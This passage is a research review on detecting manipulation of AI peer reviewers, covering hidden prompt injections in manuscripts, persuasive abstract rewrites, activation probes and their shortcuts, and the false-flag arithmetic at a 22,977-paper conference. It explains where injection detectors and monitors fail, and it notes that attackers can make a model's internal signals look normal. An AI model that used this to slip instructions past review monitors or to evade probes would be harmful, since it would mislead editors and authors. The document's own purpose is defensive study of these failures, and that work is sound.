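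A conference would need to detect the presence of a hidden instruction even when the AI reviewer ignores it, because hiding one breaks ICLR's rules. It would also need to detect the instruction's influence, to decide whether the review is still usable. Qin and colleagues designed BASIS to let an input through when the model is likely to resist the attack. That suits an assistant that should finish its user's task, but at a conference it would leave failed attempts at cheating unreported.

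The presence of an injected instruction is also easier to check from outside the reviewing model. Dong and colleagues fed records of other models' work to Qwen3-8B, and a probe on its activations detected injections about as well as the other models' own probes did. A conference that rents a commercial reviewer could therefore run a small open model on the same manuscripts and read its activations. This would show whether a paper probably contains an instruction, but not whether the instruction influenced the commercial model.

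Manuscripts are much longer than most of the test inputs. Zou and colleagues found that Attention Tracker flagged 98% to 99% of clean long documents, which contradicts Hung and colleagues' earlier report that the length of the outside text hardly affected its focus score. PIShield flagged at most 2% of the same clean documents and missed at most 2% of the attacked versions, but each attacked version contained three copies of the injected instruction, and a manuscript may contain only one.

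A better threshold alone would not fix the problem. In Kawasaki and Lee's test on long agent inputs, Attention Tracker's average AUROC was 0.57, close to guessing. They also trained a classifier that could weight each attention head separately, including heads whose attention to the user's instruction rises under attack. With training examples from the same kind of agent task, the classifier reached 0.94. There were only 51 of these inputs in total, so both figures are rough.

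Memory could be another obstacle, because standard software for recording attention stores a weight for every pair of tokens. Kawasaki and Lee found that recording attention increased memory use from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes for an input of 2,048 tokens. Since the number of pairs grows with the square of the input length, recording attention for a 10,000-token paper would add almost 190 gigabytes. Storing only the last token's weights would avoid most of this increase.

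Honest papers can also contain instructions. A paper about language models may print its prompts in an appendix, and a security paper may quote real attacks. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that PIShield may flag legitimate instructions in the text it reads. J-Lens could have a similar problem, because two of the words Gupta and Tembey looked for are "injection", which is common in medical papers, and "false", which appears in any paper that reports false positives.

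### Rewritten abstracts

A rewritten abstract gives these detectors no obvious target. It might call a modest result important, but it contains no instruction for PIShield or the Dong probe to detect. When Dong and colleagues investigated what their probe had learned, the best match for Qwen3-8B was the belief that a tool's output contained a directive about how to respond. A role probe's output would probably change little, since the original and rewritten abstracts both sound like part of a scientific paper.

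Attention is no more helpful, because a reviewer has to attend to the paper anyway. Suppose a head gives 0.2 of its attention to the reviewing instructions, 0.3 to the abstract and 0.5 to the rest of the paper. If a more persuasive abstract raises the abstract's share to 0.5 and lowers the rest of the paper's to 0.3, the instructions still receive 0.2, so the focus score does not change. A new detector could compare attention on the abstract with attention on the results, but a clear and honest abstract might cause the same shift.

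When an agent summarises a web page, any influence from a command in the page is suspect. But a manuscript is supposed to influence its reviewer, so a detector would have to separate the influence of the evidence from that of the presentation, which none of the five methods was built to do.

J-Lens is perhaps the easiest to adapt because it can look for any concept that fits in one token. If an AI reviewer's activations represent a claim as exaggerated, related words might appear in the readout even if the review never mentions the problem. However, honest authors also exaggerate, and a persuasive rewrite may succeed because the model's activations do not represent its claims as exaggerated.

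## Whether probes hold up on new kinds of input

A probe learns whatever separates the two groups of examples in its training data, which may not be what the researchers want it to detect. An accidental difference of this kind, such as the black borders of handwritten digits that the image detector relied on, is called a shortcut. A probe that relies on a shortcut can score excellently on test data that contain the same difference, but its score drops on data from another source.

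### A score of 0.998 and what explained it

In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) critically examined a near-perfect result of their own. Using Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that reads text and images, they replayed 80 recorded tasks in which an agent operates a website. They inserted a malicious instruction into one step of each task, either as a banner drawn over the screenshot or as text in the page's code or a tool's output. They trained linear probes on 48 of the tasks and tested them on 20 others, which contained 20 attacked steps and about 200 clean ones.

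The probe detected the banners with an AUROC of 0.998. The AUROC was still 0.997 when the researchers compared each attacked step only with the clean version of the same step, so the step's position in the task did not explain the result. Length did not explain it either, because a simple classifier given only the step's number, the length of the task and two measures of prompt length reached an AUROC of 0.614.

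The researchers then changed what the banner contained and kept its place, font and colour. They did not retrain the probe.

| Content of the banner | AUROC against clean steps | AUROC of the malicious banner against this one |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | – |
| Gibberish with the same number of characters | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction of similar length | 0.993 | 0.718 |
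| Coloured rectangle without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe had mostly learned to detect a banner containing text. It did not clearly distinguish malicious instructions from gibberish, but with only 20 pairs, the uncertainty range is 0.33 to 0.65, so it may have had some modest ability to do so.

The probe distinguished malicious banners more clearly from harmless instructions than from gibberish. It rated the malicious banner higher than the harmless instruction in 18 of 20 pairs, so it may have picked up some of the meaning. But Li and colleagues used only five harmless instructions, and their gibberish kept the punctuation and capital letters of the malicious banners. Typography typical of attacks could therefore explain both results.

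The harmless banners in the original plan also differed from the malicious ones in colour, length and tone. The probe barely reacted to them (0.537), so this control alone would have wrongly suggested that the probe responded only to malicious content.

For instructions inserted as text, the probes reached AUROCs of only 0.705 and 0.771, while the simple classifier scored a perfect 1.000. But the classifier used information the probes never see, the difference in length between each prompt and its clean version, which is zero for every clean step by definition. Its perfect score shows that the test data could be sorted by length but doesn't show that the probes sorted it that way. A more informative test compared the instructions with harmless inserted text of roughly the same length. The probes' AUROCs fell to 0.355 and 0.362, which means they usually scored the harmless text as more suspicious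 than the instructions.

These results come from one model and a small test set, and the researchers added the most important controls after seeing the 0.998 score. Another probe might keep more of its score under the same controls.

### Holding out whole datasets

Suppose a study takes 100 clean papers from each of conferences A and B, and 100 manipulated papers from each of conferences C and D. Every conference has its own template. With a random split, 80 papers from each conference go into training and 20 into testing. A probe that has learned only the four templates will classify all 80 test papers correctly.

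Now the researchers leave conference D out of training and test on its papers. If D's template resembles A's, the probe will classify all 100 manipulated papers as clean. The probe works the same way as before, but the random split could not reveal this weakness because every template in the test set also appeared in training.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, used leave-one-dataset-out testing on probes for malicious prompts. This method trains a probe on all the datasets except one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. The data were 105,000 texts from 18 public datasets, covering harmful requests, prompt injections and ordinary material such as company emails.

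| Model | AUROC, random split | AUROC, whole datasets held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

For Llama, the chance that a random attack ranks below a random harmless text rises from 1 in 250 to about 1 in 11. Some of this increase may come from pooling the scores of separately trained probes, because those scores may not be on the same scale.

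False positive rates varied even more than the AUROC suggests. At the same threshold, the Llama probes flagged 0.4% of the harmless texts in one held-out dataset and 17.4% in another, a set of company emails. An editor who had tested a probe only on the first kind of text would greatly underestimate its false positives on the second.

Eleven of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so recognising the dataset was enough to know the label. A classifier could identify a text's dataset from the activations 89% of the time. Still, Fomin does not claim that such shortcuts cause the whole drop. Removing 14 suspect features hardly changed the results, and accuracy also fell on datasets that contained both kinds of text.

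Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none closed the gap. One deleted the activation directions that best identified the datasets. Accuracy rose by 21 points on one held-out dataset and fell by 34 on another, probably because those directions also carry information about attacks. *Latent Undertow* (2026) repeated the test with 29 datasets and similarly concluded that probes learn a mixture of malicious intent and the surface attributes of particular datasets.

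Asking the model to classify the input recovers a little of the performance that probes lose on new kinds of data. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, appended a short classification request to the input, read the activations at the end of that request, and then discarded the request so that the model's reply stayed the same. On held-out datasets, this raised the average AUROC by 0.038 for a Llama model and 0.032 for a Gemma model, but only 0.006 for a Qwen model. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign". The improvement is therefore not evidence that the probe got better at detecting intent, and David and Fomin don't claim that it is.

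### Evidence that some probes transfer

Some probes do much better on unfamiliar data, including the linear probes that Dong and colleagues trained to detect injected instructions. In a further comparison, these had an average AUROC of 0.964, while one type of more complex network averaged 0.909. Fomin saw the same pattern on Llama, where the linear probe scored 0.912 on held-out datasets and a small neural network scored 0.841. Perhaps more flexible probes learn shortcuts more easily. Dong and colleagues' linear probes may have scored higher than Fomin's largely because they had a narrower target, whereas Fomin mixed several kinds of malicious text.

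Even with the loss, activation probes can outperform the alternatives. At a false positive rate of about 3.5%, Fomin's probe detected 68% of the injections hidden in outside material, while a Llama model that read and judged the texts detected 46%.

Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, searched eight models for internal signatures of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model produce what it was trained to refuse. One of the models, Mamba, has a quite different architecture from the rest. In all eight, a simple classifier could separate jailbreaks from ordinary prompts using compressed activations. They then used this signal to skip the layers that reacted most strongly, which stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and disturbed only 6 of 100 ordinary prompts.

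The consistency across models is encouraging, but the test was narrow. Most of the jailbreaks were orders to adopt a persona or ignore safety rules, and the 100 test jailbreaks came from the same collection as the training set. Kadali and Papalexakis also trained new classifiers for each model, so the result doesn't mean one detector would work on all eight. The two kinds of prompt already separated in the early layers, which mostly represent local wording, so a classifier that read only the text might have done as well.

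### Probes in deployed systems

A hidden instruction of 20 tokens makes up a large part of a short prompt but a tiny part of a paper. Suppose a probe gives each token of the instruction a score of 4 and every other token a score of −1. The average score is 1 in a text of 50 tokens, but −0.99 in a paper of 10,000 tokens, which is almost the same as the −1 of a clean paper.

Kramár and colleagues ran into this problem with Google DeepMind's probes for detecting cyberattacks. Their long test inputs were mostly computer code and averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table compares several ways of combining the scores of individual tokens.

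| How the probe combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Average weighted towards relevant tokens | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest weighted average over any ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Weighted average, trained on long inputs too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

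Taking the highest score prevents the dilution but gives a long document more chances to trigger a false alarm. If one in 10,000 stretches of honest text scores above the threshold, and the stretches are independent, an honest document with 10,000 of them has a 63% chance of a false alarm. One version of the highest-score probe flagged 82% of the harmless long inputs.

Training on long inputs also worked, but it took 22 times the resources. Papers are far shorter than these inputs, so training on them should be more manageable for a conference, and the plain average might not fail as completely.

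False alarms were also more common on honest inputs that resembled attacks. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected, which used ten-token stretches, flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests but 6.7% of legitimate short questions about cybersecurity. For an AI reviewer, similar false alarms might come from a security paper that quotes real injections, or an honest paper with a very persuasive abstract.

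The strongest argument for probes is their low cost. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected cost less than one ten-thousandth as much as having a language model check every input. When Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the 8% of inputs on which the probe was least certain, the combination had a lower error rate than either method alone, although the margins of error were wide.

Anthropic uses a similar arrangement against jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a month-long run on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe checked every exchange and passed about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. Together they flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal, using roughly one fortieth of the computation of an earlier system that ran a large classifier on everything. Fewer than one in 100 of the exchanges the probe passed on were flagged,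 so the probe would have been unreliable on its own. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, which is a bad sign for a tool that would process only scientific text.

Both companies looked for dangerous requests, whose content is easier to recognise than that of a persuasive abstract. An adversary who targets a model's internal signals can also make those signals look normal.

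### Attacks without instructions and instructions without attacks

A rewritten paper contains no instructions for the reviewer, and detectors of injected text tend to fail on attacks without instructions. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 detectors on attacks against AI agents that browse the web. The detectors took text or images as input rather than the agent's activations, but several were trained on examples, as probes are.

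For most kinds of attack that contained an explicit instruction, at least one of five text detectors raised the alarm in 40% to 100% of cases. Without an explicit instruction, the detectors caught 8% of the manipulated image captions and none of the web page text. They also missed explicit instructions surrounded by other text, as in fake pop-up windows, of which they caught 1.4%. In another test, the best detector's success rate fell from 70% to 36% when the researchers rewrote malicious comments to keep their purpose without giving an order.

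A classifier trained on malicious comments caught 90% of other malicious comments but no other kind of attack. A probe trained on papers with rewritten abstracts could similarly miss papers with reworked discussion sections.

Liu and colleagues also calculated how false alarms add up over a page. Their combined detector flagged 2.5% of harmless comments, but a page had 6.7 comments on average, so about 15.5% of harmless pages would contain at least one flagged comment. At the same rate, a paper checked as 100 separate paragraphs would have a 92% chance of a false alarm. Both calculations assume that errors are independent, so they probably overestimate the chance of a false alarm.

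The opposite mistake is to treat every instruction as an attack. Earlier tests of agents rarely included helpful instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page asking the customer to log in, so a defence could do well by blocking all third-party instructions. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) includes at least one helpful instruction of this kind in each of its 60 tasks. GPT-4o completed 53% of the tasks without any defence, 10% with a text filter called PIGuard, and none with another called ProtectAI.

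PromptGuard 2, the classifier that did poorly against SafeReview's attacks, did no harm when there was no attack. Under attack, it discarded everything a tool had returned as soon as it found one suspicious passage, and GPT-4o's success rate fell from 56% to 21%. More than a quarter of the attacks still worked.

These filters also work on text rather than activations, so their figures do not apply to activation probes. But unmanipulated papers contain instructions too, such as the steps of a laboratory protocol, and a test set without such papers would make any detector look better than it is.

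### The controls a manuscript study needs

The easiest way to build a dataset is to use published papers as the clean examples and have a language model rewrite other papers as the manipulated ones. This is also the riskiest way, because a probe could then score close to 1.0 just by recognising AI prose, the writing habits of one field, or a template.

Pairing each original paper with its rewritten version removes differences in field. Both versions must go in the same set, training or test, because otherwise the probe is tested on near-copies of papers it was trained on. Rewriting often changes a paper's length, so the researchers should match the versions for length and report how well a classifier does using only length and a few other simple counts. Comparing the probe with a second classifier, trained on the text alone, would show whether the activations add anything.

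AI-assisted editing needs its own control. Every original should also appear in a version that the same language model has edited for grammar and clarity, as an honest author might have asked it to. For attacks like Gal's search over 20 abstracts, researchers could make an even closer comparison, between the winning abstract and one picked at random from the other 19. Both would come from the same model and the same search, so the probe would have to detect whatever the selection added.

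Writing quality is harder to match because a successful rewrite may make the paper clearer. Human readers could rate clarity without knowing which version they had, and the researchers could then compare manipulated papers with honest ones that have the same clarity rating and AI score. The honest group should include papers by excellent writers and by people writing in a second language, since they are the most likely to be wrongly accused.

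The banner experiment could be adapted to hidden instructions with little change. The controls would be gibberish of the same length in the same place, and a harmless instruction such as a note to the typesetter. The test should use far more than five harmless instructions and far more than 20 papers. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so reducing the margin of error in the gibberish comparison from about 0.16 to 0.03 would take roughly 570 pairs.

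The final test should hold out whole venues and rewriting methods, preferably at the same time. For instance, researchers might train a probe on machine-learning papers with rewritten abstracts, then test it on medical papers that a different language model has rewritten from introduction to conclusion. They should set the alarm's threshold before they see papers from the new venue and report the false positive rate for each venue, because an average could hide differences as large as those in Fomin's data.

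## What a flag would mean at a conference with 22,977 papers

An alarm's usefulness depends on how many papers it screens, how many of them are manipulated, and what the organisers do with a flag. AAAI-26 is a realistic example because it gave every fully reviewed paper an official AI review.

### The AAAI-26 pilot

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-5 reviewed all 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under $1 per paper. GPT-5 assessed each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in five stages. It could run code to check calculations and search the web for related work. It then wrote a draft review, criticised the draft and revised it. Every paper also had at least two human reviews. The AI review contained no score or recommendation, and people made all the decisions.

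In a voluntary survey with 5,834 responses, participants rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews gave more weight to minor issues. Only 13.8% of the reviewers and chairs who responded said the AI review had changed their view of the paper, so a manipulated AI review would probably have had limited influence.

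Biswas and colleagues also planted 783 errors in published papers. The full system found 64% of them, while a single prompt to the same model found 43%. Some of the errors were trivial. Two people who checked a sample of 35 agreed that 22 were errors a reviewer should catch.

Venues will probably rely more on AI reviews as the models improve. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared reviews by Claude Opus 4.8 with 134 reviews by well-paid human experts, across 124 papers. The AI reviews won on every criterion measured, and their rate of incorrect claims was about a third of the human rate. Another model, GPT-5.5, did most of the judging, but former journal editors also judged a sample.

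The experts' task was to help authors improve a draft, so the result is weak evidence about deciding which papers to accept. Older models made those decisions badly. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes a test of six OpenAI models on 137 manuscripts from a conference that accepted fewer than a quarter of its submissions. Four models accepted nearly everything, and o3 and GPT-5 accepted about two-thirds.

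### Did AAAI screen for manipulation?

AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) mentions safeguards, some using AI and some conventional, to "detect and flag adversarial attacks". AAAI had also tested the system against known attacks. Few details are public, and Biswas and colleagues do not report how many papers the safeguards flagged.

GPT-5 received the text extracted from each PDF and images of its pages, so invisible instructions could have reached the model unless a safeguard caught them. A second model checked the finished reviews for problems such as bias, but it was not given the papers.

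The organisers also kept their exact prompts secret and did not let authors try the system before submitting, which made it harder to tune a paper to the reviewer. An author could still have practised on GPT-5 with their own prompts, and abstracts tuned under one set of reviewing instructions often work under another.

### From an AUROC to a number of papers

Suppose AAAI had also run an internal alarm, with the threshold set to flag 1% of honest papers. Assume that 2% of the papers were manipulated (AAAI published no estimate) and that the suspicion scores of honest and manipulated papers follow two normal distributions (bell curves) with equal variance.

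Two per cent of 22,977 is about 460 manipulated papers. That leaves 22,517 honest ones, of which the alarm flags about 225. The number of manipulated papers it catches depends on $d$, the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),\qquad \text{share caught}=\Phi(d-2.33)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. We use 2.33 because 1% of honest papers score more than 2.33 standard deviations above the average for honest papers.

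For an AUROC of 0.84, the distance is $d=0.99\times\sqrt{2}=1.41$, since $\Phi(0.99)=0.84$. The threshold is 0.92 standard deviations above the average manipulated paper, so about 18% of manipulated papers score above it. The alarm catches 82 of the 460 manipulated papers. It raises 307 flags in all, and 27% of them are correct.

| AUROC | Manipulated papers caught, of 460 | Honest papers flagged | Share of flags that are correct | The same share if 10% are manipulated |
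|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 28 | 225 | 11% | 41% |
| 0.84 | 82 | 225 | 27% | 67% |
| 0.95 | 230 | 225 | 51% | 85% |

The last column uses 2,298 manipulated papers and 207 false flags. The same detector's flags are far more likely to be correct when manipulation is common. An editor who doesn't know how common it is can't tell which column applies.

All three AUROCs come from other tasks, so a detector of persuasively rewritten papers could do much worse. Xu and colleagues used Mahalanobis distance to predict which short answers a judge would mark down, and it reached 0.71. In Gupta and Tembey's tests of injected instructions, the Dong probe reached 0.84 and Attention Tracker reached 0.95, though the 0.95 covers only attacks that succeeded.

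The bell curves also give only a rough estimate. Mishra and colleagues' physics experiment allows a check, because they published both AUROCs and detection rates. At a false positive rate of 10%, the formula predicts that their probe would catch 39% of cases and their simpler classifier 33%. They actually caught 29% and 36%, so the probe caught fewer cases despite its higher AUROC.

Raising the threshold would protect honest authors. With an AUROC of 0.95 and 2% of papers manipulated, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.03% for nine in ten flags to be correct. At that rate, the alarm would flag about 7 honest papers and catch 62 manipulated ones, missing nearly 400. Confirming such a low rate would also be hard, since a test on 10,000 honest papers would produce only about three false flags.

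### What a flag can justify

Rejecting papers on a flag alone would be indefensible at these rates. Even with the best of the three detectors, about half the rejected papers would contain no manipulation.

Conferences have already rejected papers with the help of detectors, though for other offences. In 2026 NeurIPS required papers in its position paper track to be substantially written by people. NeurIPS (2026) reports that the chairs ran Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, on about 970 submissions. They rejected 178 with no ordinary right of appeal, 77 of them on Pangram's score alone. For another 123, they gave authors the chance to prove, for example with a version history, that they had followed the rules.

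The chairs had two advantages over an editor using an alarm for manipulated manuscripts. Audits had estimated Pangram's false positive rate at below 0.1%, and AI-written text was common in the track, where 28% of submissions got the maximum score. The chairs still acknowledged that authors who use AI heavily but responsibly often look the same as those who break the rules.

The ICML conference had stronger evidence when it rejected 497 papers in 2026 because their designated reviewers had used AI after agreeing not to. As Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, explain, the organisers hid an instruction in every PDF that told a language model to put two particular phrases in its review. The chance of picking any given pair was below one in ten billion, and a person checked every flagged review. An author accused on the basis of activations would get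 a number, with no phrase on the page to examine or dispute. (A venue that uses this trap would also have to run any detector of hidden instructions on the original files, or it would flag every paper.)

A human check is much easier to justify. With an AUROC of 0.84, 307 papers would need another look, or 1.3% of the total. Of these, 82 would be manipulated, compared with about six in a random sample of the same size. An honest author would lose little if a flag only led to one more human review, especially if the reviewer did not know why the editor had asked for it. An editor could quickly find hidden text by comparing the file's text with what appears on the page. For a rewritten paper, the reviewer would have to work out whether the evidence supports the claims, which is most of the work of an ordinary review.

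A second AI review would cost even less, about $300 for all 307 papers at the pilot's rate. It should come from a different model, but manipulation that works on one model often works on another, so a second favourable review would not rule out manipulation. An unfavourable one wouldn't prove cheating either, because AI reviewers also disagree about honest papers. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026), six AI reviewers rated the same 150 submissions to ICLR 2027, and the rank correlation between any two models' ratings was between 0.15 and 0.66.

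### Who would be wrongly flagged

The 225 honest papers would not be a random selection. If the alarm reacts to polished AI prose, many will be by people who used a language model to correct their English. *Beyond Imitation* says most conferences allow this if authors disclose it. Leysen and colleagues cite a count in which 64% of ICLR 2026 submissions disclosed AI use, nearly all for editing or polishing. A year later, AI-use statements were compulsory, and none of the 160 submissions they drew at random reported using no AI.

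Suppose the alarm flags 1.4% of honest papers that were edited with AI and 0.3% of other honest papers. If 64% of honest papers were edited with AI, the overall false-positive rate is about 1%, but about 202 of the wrongly flagged papers would be AI-edited and only 24 would not. A conference that reported only the overall rate would hide this difference.

Little direct evidence shows how large the difference would be, because the activation studies did not include honest papers edited with AI. The NeurIPS chairs used GPT-5.5 to edit passages from ten papers in various ways, then tested Pangram on them. It flagged none of the permissible edits, such as proofreading and light copy-editing. With only ten passages for each kind of edit, the true rate of flags could still be as high as 26%. The result also may not apply to an activation alarm, because Pangram detects AI writing and the alarm may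 respond to something else.

Normal submissions are also changing fast. Pangram attributed at least half of the text to AI in 28.5% of submissions to the NeurIPS position paper track in 2025 and in 70.5% in 2026. An anomaly detector built on the 2025 papers could have treated many honest 2026 submissions as unusual. Organisers would have to rebuild the reference set every year, and any undetected manipulated papers in it would count as normal.

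False accusations can also change how people write. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, who changed her style after a prospective client found AI flags on a sample she says she wrote herself. In science, the burden could be greatest for authors writing in a second language, who would have to choose between clumsy English and a higher risk of suspicion.

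### Who can read the activations

AAAI could not have run this alarm, because it used GPT-5 through OpenAI's interface, which returned text, not the model's activations. The agreement also barred OpenAI from logging the papers or the reviews, so nobody could have checked them later. A monitor would have had to run inside OpenAI's systems while GPT-5 processed the papers.

Gupta and Tembey assume a defender with full access to the model, which they consider realistic for someone running an open model. *PromptShield* (2025) notes that Attention Tracker relies on attention scores, which may be unavailable for closed models. The PromptShield detector uses only the text, so it works with both open and closed models.

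Google and Anthropic already run probes to catch dangerous requests. A model's provider could also run this probe and send the conference a score with each review. The conference would then have to trust a threshold it could not inspect and would need the provider to repeat the validation after every model update.

Reading a small open model's activations on the same papers could work for detecting hidden instructions, but it is less promising for detecting rewritten papers. Different AI reviewers' ratings agree only weakly, so wording that raised the official reviewer's rating may not affect the open model.

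The conference could also use the open model as its official reviewer. This would make every signal available and keep confidential manuscripts on the conference's own computers, but the reviews might be worse.

Some closed systems expose a confidence signal. Jev, one of the reviewer models in Leysen and colleagues' study, returns a probability for each possible rating instead of writing text. A venue could monitor those probabilities without access to activations, but it could not tell from them whether the confidence came from the evidence or the wording.

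### Scoring a neutral rewrite

An alternative method tests the influence of wording directly, without using activations. A language model rewrites the paper in a plain, standard style, keeping the data, methods and results the same, and the AI reviewer scores both versions. If the original gets a 7 and the rewrite gets a 5, wording may account for two points of the score. If both get a 7, the score doesn't depend on the style that the rewrite removed.

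AI reviewers are inconsistent, so one review of each version is not enough. Suppose repeated ratings of the same paper have a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The difference between two single reviews then has a standard deviation of $0.6\times\sqrt{2}=0.85$. Keeping false alarms at 1% would require a threshold of about a 2-point drop, which is more than most manipulation achieves. With eight reviews of each version, the standard deviation of the difference in mean scores falls to 0.3 and the threshold to 0.7 points.

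The cost would be manageable. Leysen and colleagues paid an average of 5.8 cents per review, and Baumann and colleagues paid about 25 cents to rewrite a paper. At those prices, sixteen reviews and one rewrite would cost about $1.18 per paper, or roughly $27,000 for all 22,977 papers. Checking only the 307 flagged papers would cost about $360.

The harder problem is that honest papers also benefit from good presentation. When Li and colleagues toned down the emphasis on favourable results in ordinary submissions, scores fell by an average of 0.30 points. If a neutral rewrite lowered every honest paper's score by that much, the 0.7-point threshold would flag about 9% of them, or more than 2,000 papers. The organisers could raise the threshold to 1 point, but would then miss many successful manipulations.

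The rewriting model may also damage a technical argument, which would lower an honest paper's score, or keep an inflated claim because it looks like part of the content.

Xu and colleagues tested something close to this on short answers. Rewriting the text to remove damaging cues affected scores less than subtracting the bias direction from the judge's activations. But they had added those cues themselves and were not trying to detect manipulation, so the experiment does not show how well a neutral rewrite would work on a whole manuscript whose author had tuned it to a reviewer.

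A venue could also avoid accusing anyone by having the AI reviewer score only neutral versions. Authors would then gain less from tuning their style, and editors would not have to decide whether a well-written paper was suspicious. Human reviewers would still read the original. The venue would first have to show that the rewriting preserved the scientific content and that the new scores agreed with expert judgment at least as well as the old ones.
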